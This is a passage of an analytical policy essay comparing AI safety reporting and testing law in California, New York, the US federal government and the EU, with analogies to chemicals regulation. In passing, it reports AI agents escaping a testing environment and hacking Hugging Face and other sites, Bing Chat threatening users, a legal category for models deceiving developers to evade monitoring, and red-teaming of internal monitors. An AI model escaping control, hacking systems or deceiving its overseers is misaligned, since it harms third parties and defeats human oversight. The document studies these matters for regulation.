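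EPA is also reconsidering how it evaluates existing chemicals. A rule it issued in 2024 bars it from lowering its estimates of workers' exposure on the assumption that they wear protective equipment. In 2025 it proposed to consider information about how workplaces use such equipment. An article in the National Law Review notes that EPA has not made clear whether this would affect its estimates of exposure, its finding on risk or only the restrictions that follow. The answer could matter a lot for 1,1,2-trichloroethane, because the draft found an unreasonable risk only to workers. EPA would need better evidence of what workers wear than the industry's glove survey provided in the ethylhexanoic acid case.

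## 2023–2026: Reporting duties for AI developers in the United States

The first federal reporting duty for AI developers avoided the Catch-22 of chemicals law. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training, or planning to train, very large models. The duty depended on how much computation a company used, which the company knew before training began, so officials did not have to suspect that a model was dangerous.

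The order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) during training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By most estimates, no model at the time had used 10<sup>26</sup>. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days.

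Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information about industries that matter to national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run, so at first the order did not require them to run any.

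In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the department about any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months, and then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The rule would have largely solved the problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which regulators cannot question a company they do not know about. But Commerce had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The next month, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the revocation might stall the rule permanently.

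### Whether to wait for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened, an unusual step on a state bill. In an open letter, Zoe Lofgren and other representatives said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling for risk management "rooted in science and fact".

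Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, made a more careful case for waiting. They argued that policymakers should hold the evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. They proposed that researchers first map the ways AI could cause harm and measure its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Policymakers would then agree in advance which findings would justify which responses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton added that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of an AI catastrophe. These concerns are reasonable, because a rule aimed at the wrong risk can cost a lot and be hard to repeal, and it may tie companies to tests that soon stop being useful.

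Casper and colleagues replied by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, as a ban on an ingredient does for a food company. Process rules govern how the developer does its work, and their equivalent in food law is the nutrition label. The researchers argued that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence.

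Casper and colleagues also argued that the existing evidence is biased towards showing little harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on how it arose. Researchers can easily detect a model's openly racist statements, but subtler bias is harder to measure. A long run of successes can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. And much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the researchers' argument was wrong.

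"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, including registration of models, internal and independent risk assessments, and incident reports. By its assessment in February 2025, the United States had met one of these goals by setting up a government AI safety institute. The country had proposed rules towards two others, on registration and computing power, and had nothing for the remaining twelve.

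Their main argument fits the chemicals record well. EPA had too little evidence to require the tests that would have produced more. But they treat process rules as nearly harmless, and describe the worst outcome of a badly drawn computing threshold as some unnecessary paperwork. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose test results also gives a company a reason not to test.

Casper and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, quoting legal advice that warns companies against writing down hazards because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the documents. They propose making documentation compulsory. That should work if the rule requires companies to carry out assessments, as some of their goals do. If companies only have to hand over existing assessments, they still have an incentive to stay ignorant. Casper and colleagues also address the worry that reporting rules will lead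 to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. They are probably right, but a company that expects bad results has good reason to fear that the evidence will persuade them.

The two sides disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. Bommasani's group had asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. Its members also favoured incident reporting and a registry, though they did not say what regulators should do about either. The two sides still disagreed mostly about how to treat bills like SB 1047, which combined reporting duties with limits on release.

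### The California experts' report

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It supported policies that generate evidence, though it did not endorse any bill. It took a broad view of evidence that included simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, and noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

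The report recommended that developers publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers had scored an average of 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for effects in use. The report also called for legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often let them ban people who test their models for safety flaws. It supported whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents like those for aircraft and vaccines.

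Its historical cases were meant to show why governments should act early. Engineers built the internet for a small group of trusted users, and its security was still weak in 1988, when a graduate student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Congress settled for a one-line warning on cigarette packets in 1966, and it took decades of lawsuits to reveal what the companies knew. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

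The report balanced these with three successes. Seat belts became compulsory in new American cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and did not make cars less useful. Builders still put up houses every day under very detailed building codes. Pesticide regulators required extensive toxicity studies but allowed exceptions in emergencies.

The tobacco and oil companies had the evidence and hid it, so those cases support disclosure and outside checks. They are much less helpful for dealing with a company that has not looked for evidence. The pesticide case addresses that problem, but through licensing. The experts praised that system but did not recommend anything nearly as strong for AI. They acknowledged that the value of disclosure is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", which was one of their reasons for wanting outside assessments.

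### What SB 53 requires

Wiener put many of the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and counts both the original training run and any later training. It covers a company as soon as the company starts training such a model, even if the model is never released. A company has extra duties as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

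The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

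| Duty | Who must comply | Does it require a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Only if the company's own framework promises one |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover catastrophic risk | No, it summarises assessments made under the framework |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | No, it covers "any assessment" the company has made |
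| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, it covers incidents the company has discovered |
| Protect staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | No, it helps the state learn what staff already know |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 does not specify any tests or set a maximum level of risk. However, a company must comply with what it publishes, so a promise to run an evaluation becomes enforceable, which is the closest the law comes to a power to require tests.

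The law also gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company commits to a specific evaluation every three months, the state can fine it for missing one. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate". A company can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't reward more demanding frameworks, though customers and rivals may push companies to promise more, and the biggest developers had published frameworks before any law required them to.

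In the report that accompanies a new model, a smaller frontier developer has to give little more than its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none took part, it can simply say so. A company can include all this in its usual system card, and may redact trade secrets and security details.

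A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The company therefore chooses the assessment, writes the summary and can influence the timing. The state still receives information about models that are not for sale, which a duty that began at release would not cover.

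### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
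- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being hurt or anything damaged. In this respect SB 53 requires less than TSCA did in 1976, because TSCA made companies report substantial risks even if nobody had yet been harmed. An AI company whose model escapes and injures no one may have nothing to report. Both laws cover only what the company knows, and neither requires it to search its records.

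SB 53's main whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the burden of persuasion shifts to the developer, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

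*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general employment law still protects other staff in the state who report a breach of SB 53 to the government or a manager, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has protection for reporting that the company broke its own framework, but much less for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Neither law lists journalists among the people an employee may safely tell, so these laws would probably not have helped the employees who spoke to Mills.

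Only the attorney general can seek fines, which apply only to large developers and are limited to $1 million per violation. The smallest of these companies earns that much about every eighteen hours. The same fines apply to a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the legislative session, lists what lawmakers had removed to reduce opposition. The earlier drafts set a maximum fine of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. They also required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and counted some categories of incident even if they did no harm.

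Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits of whether a company was following its own safety plan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had delayed the audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They would not have required any particular test, but they would have made it riskier for a company to promise a test and then not run it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that without audits the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

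### New York and the federal government

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to make it less strict and closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it differs from California's law mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to publish more detailed frameworks.

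The shorter deadline would help officials respond to an incident that is still under way. It does not require companies to look for incidents, and it applies only to incidents that meet the legal definition. More detailed frameworks could do more to produce evidence, because if a company has to describe its testing precisely, the state can hold it to that description.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and argues that a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. If so, the states are agreeing to make developers describe their tests before any state has tried requiring them to run one.

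Federal officials have opposed these laws, mainly because they say overregulation would slow AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. It was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) set out the decisions California faced in implementing it. Several bills in Congress would set federal requirements.

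### SB 53's first year

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) opened an online portal for the new reports. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers can use it to confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use of their models, and members of the public can also report incidents. The public knows little about the reports received so far. The filings are exempt from public records requests. The office's first annual report on incidents, with companies' names removed, and the attorney general's report on whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. SB 53 does not require any public account of the internal-use summaries, even an anonymized one, so voters may never learn whether the summaries are adequate.

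In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The break-in showed the limits of SB 53. State officials said it did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to Pho. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

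The legislature chose a threshold that required actual harm for most kinds of incident, which excluded the near misses from which officials would learn most about what may come next. The public learned of this incident because OpenAI disclosed it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company of that size can handle extra reporting more easily than a smaller rival can, so the request does not prove that stricter duties would be easy for everyone, but it does weaken the argument that leading developers could not cope with them.

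Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. About a month later, he subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and the risks they posed, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. SB 53 does not let the state order a test or demand the full assessment behind a summary, so Bonta could compel the evidence only through an investigation, which he began after the break-in.

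On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, which the state blames on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. SB 53 does not generally require safeguards to be adequate. It could support a claim like this only if OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled people about its risks or safeguards, and the fine would then be at most $1 million per violation. The case may bring out more evidence than SB 53, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, but lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong.

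Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that will give policymakers better evidence for later laws. California still needs more people who can evaluate models, and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. The Department of Technology must give its first advice on coverage by January 2027. Under the law, the department is to look for definitions that outsiders can verify. This would be an improvement, because companies now largely decide for themselves whether they have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 has no equivalent of the quarterly notices that Commerce proposed in 2024.

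### What to disclose about internal models

SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use but does not specify what they should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with a list of questions for developers. The list would apply to any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as writing research code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Most earlier definitions of internal use covered only models that a company keeps to itself, so they left out public models that also help train their successors.

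The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some would require tests. A developer would report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks for AI research and software engineering, whenever it made a major update and at least every 90 days. It would also say whether it had tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it, and how the model scored on tests for misaligned behaviour.

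The company can answer other questions just by counting. These include how much of its internal computing goes to these models, whether the models usually work for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

These may be the most useful questions on the list. Charnock and colleagues concede that their benchmarks may soon be too easy to reveal much about the best models, while a figure for human review will still be informative after the next model is released. Such figures also resemble the facts about production and exposure that EPA needed before it could write a test rule. The company already has these figures or could collect them cheaply, and they show where a failure would matter most. They do not show whether a model is dangerous, but a regulator could use them to decide which models to test.

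Companies have reason to object that reporting a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal a new project to competitors, or push them to speed up their own. A description of safeguards could also help someone, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only general summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already share some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic has said that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. It also let David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems, and he found several new weaknesses.

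Rein's work also shows the limits of a questionnaire. Anthropic could have described its monitoring accurately without mentioning those weaknesses, because it had not known about them. Charnock and colleagues also accept that confidentiality cannot remove a company's fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but they answer that finding a dangerous practice early is in the developer's own interest. That is true if the danger would otherwise lead to an accident the company has to pay for, but it is less persuasive if the practice is profitable and the harm would fall mostly on other people. Under SB 53, such a company could leave the question out of its assessments and would then have no findings on it to summarise.

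## 2025–2026: European demands for safety documents and access to models

European law makes it harder for a developer to leave a question out of its assessments. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to evaluate any model they offer in Europe that poses "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not.

### Which models the Act covers

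Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread because a model is so capable or so widely used. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This category includes models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models to it.

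A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to convince the Commission.

The Act has a gap for internal models. Kodama and Chen note that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a company later sells such a model, officials can ask how it was developed. A model that a company never offers to anyone, like Anthropic's Model 2, may fall outside the Act.

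Article 55 imposes four duties on the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack. SB 53 has no equivalent of the evaluation duty, but Article 55 doesn't specify which tests the provider must run.

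### The Code of Practice

The details are in the July 2025 Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining which capabilities would make a model too risky, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will use. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The largest developers already had similar policies. OpenAI, for instance, based its new Frontier Governance Framework on its existing Preparedness Framework.

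The signatory also writes a model report for each model, setting out the risks it considered, its evaluations and their results, its safeguards, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Unlike the summaries California receives, these samples give officials some raw evidence to compare with the company's conclusions.

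The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, so European officials may first read about the model's risks on the day the public starts using it. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim report. Under TSCA, by contrast, a chemical company must notify EPA at least 90 days before production. An AI company must also update its report if it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

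The Code requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations and suggests methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It is more specific about testing conditions. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code calls for evaluators to have enough computing power and staff, and at least 20 working days with the model before release. They should also have access to the model's internal reasoning and to a version with few safeguards, where the assessment needs it and security allows. Testing that version matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear less capable than it is.

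Independent outside evaluators should normally test each new model too, with similar resources. A signatory may do without them in two cases. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, which means roughly that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known feature that would make it riskier. In the second, the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

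The first exception saves money on minor updates, but it relies on benchmarks to detect any new danger, and Anthropic has found that some of its own benchmarks no longer register capability gains. The second exception could become routine if there are few qualified evaluators.

Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must follow up at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and then explain its root cause in a final report. A breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas in California the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

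Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting the duties in Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with the Code's, item by item, and warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This is a mild penalty default, since a company can avoid the extra scrutiny by signing.

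### What the Commission can compel

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties during their first year, so the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the dialogues as a "first tool of choice". The Commission planned to continue them after 2 August 2026 and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

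The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, officials may ask for the documents that the Act requires, or for anything else they need to assess whether the provider complies. They have to state their legal basis and purpose, specify what they want and set a deadline. They do not have to suspect that the model is dangerous or that the provider has broken a rule.

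The AI Office may also test a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so if the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation but is not required.

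*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logs that would record their activity, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass the next round of tests.

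Article 93 allows stronger measures. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also restrict the sale of the model, or withdraw or recall the model. The provider may first offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the rules.

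An intentional or negligent breach can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for ignoring a request or refusing access, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the same maximum for those offences as for the others. A provider therefore cannot count on a smaller fine by withholding evidence of a breach.

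| What the Commission can do | What it needs first | What EPA needs for the nearest power under TSCA |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information | A need for them in assessing compliance | For a test order, a need for the data in a risk evaluation; before 2016, signs of possible risk or of large-scale production and exposure |
| Test the model itself | Insufficient information from the provider, or an investigation of systemic risk | No close equivalent, since companies run the tests |
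| Require the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | A finding of unreasonable risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate | A finding of unreasonable risk |

The provisions in the first two rows largely avoid the Catch-22 of the 1976 chemicals law. A European provider must test from the start because of the amount of computation it used, and officials can ask to see the results without giving a reason for concern.

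But the Act has no obvious equivalent of EPA's test order. The Commission can demand information and run its own experiments, but no article expressly lets it tell a provider to run a particular test. To require one, it would have to argue that the provider's existing evaluation fell short of Article 55. The burden of persuasion also remains mostly with the Commission. A provider needs no approval to release a model, and if the evidence of danger is inconclusive, the model stays on sale, as a chemical does in the United States.

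### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had asked how companies secured their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

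These were sensible choices, because testing the finished model would answer few of these questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cited a report that the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact. The Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

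Both companies had received requests by mid-October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described requests about their models' break-ins that summer. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent them after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. These requests were probably a second round, since that sequence fits the Commission's stated policy of talking to companies first. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) closely match those of August, so Euronews may have been describing the original letters.

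Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. It can be fined for ignoring a binding decision that demands information. Euractiv describes a similar process for AI, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one that carries the threat of a fine.

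The AI Act doesn't draw this distinction. Article 91 mentions only one kind of request, which the provider must answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The Commission thus appears to have chosen a gentler procedure than the law requires. This gives a cooperative company time to correct a weak answer, but an uncooperative one can use the extra round to delay. Every request must include a deadline, but Virkkunen did not make the August deadlines public.

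By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine, compulsory evaluation or recall, or published the answers, which the Act's confidentiality rules protect. After three months, this is little sign of weak enforcement. Christoph compares the AI Office's record with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, officials opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

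Officials made their threats more explicit. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could withdraw or recall models. By then, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cornelißen does not mention any use of Article 92 to get access.

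### How the Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* by the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. A Commission official supported that account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages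 OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

The official's account of what the AI Office knew is more credible than Benifei's. The official was speaking for the institution that received the notice, while Benifei sits in Parliament, which has no right to see confidential incident reports as they arrive. He may well have learned of the break-in from the blog post, as the public did. But the Commission had some interest in appearing well informed, and the official did not say how long before the post OpenAI's notice arrived.

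Benifei's larger complaint, that officials depended on OpenAI, is partly right whichever account is correct. DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology firms, objected similarly that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, but without OpenAI's disclosure, officials would have had no suspect.

OpenAI's later reporting was uneven. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Regnier confirmed in early September that the Commission had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a website in May, but he would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites a press account that OpenAI's leaders had known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident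 de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident from May, an attack on the software repository RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company.

That omission may have been legal, because the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the one at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. It would be harder to say that the Act covers a break-in by an unreleased model alone, because models still in development are excluded.

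### Who chooses the tests and who checks them

Under the Act, providers still choose most of their own tests. Signatories to the Code also define their own risk levels and decide whether a result is acceptable. A company could therefore meet the formal requirements with an evaluation that is unlikely to find anything, as some companies did with their REACH dossiers.

The Code requires testing to be "state of the art", a standard that changes with the field, instead of prescribing particular tests. It also sets minimum conditions for testing and gives outsiders a role. This is probably the better approach, but it works only if someone competent can recognise a weak evaluation and insist on another. The term "state of the art" is vague, which makes it hard to enforce against a company that employs many of the people who define it.

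The AI Office may not have enough such people. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also taken on other work, including enforcing rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

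The number of files is manageable. In 2024, the US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to pass a threshold ten times higher than Europe's. Even if several times as many pass the European threshold, the AI Office could read every model report, which the European chemicals agency could not do with dossiers on more than 21,000 substances. But checking a report thoroughly takes much longer than reading it. EPA took an average of two years to assess the results of its chemical tests, and a frontier model may be replaced in that time.

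The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but it must take into account any contract they have had with a provider in the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers are the main customers for evaluations. The Commission could address any resulting shortage by training its own evaluators or paying outsiders enough to turn down developers' contracts. Either would cost more than sending requests for information.

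## 2026: Washington's voluntary accord and proposals for mandatory testing

American officials have no law like Europe's that lets them demand a frontier model and test it, so in 2026 they could test a model before its release only if the developer agreed. The Trump administration tried to expand this voluntary testing with a secret testing framework in August and a signed accord in September, while members of Congress drafted bills to make testing compulsory.

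### Early access by agreement

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which the government and selected "trusted partners" could use a new model for up to 30 days before its release. The agencies also had to write classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security led that work, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The threshold depends on a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems, but its level is secret. The scheme gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

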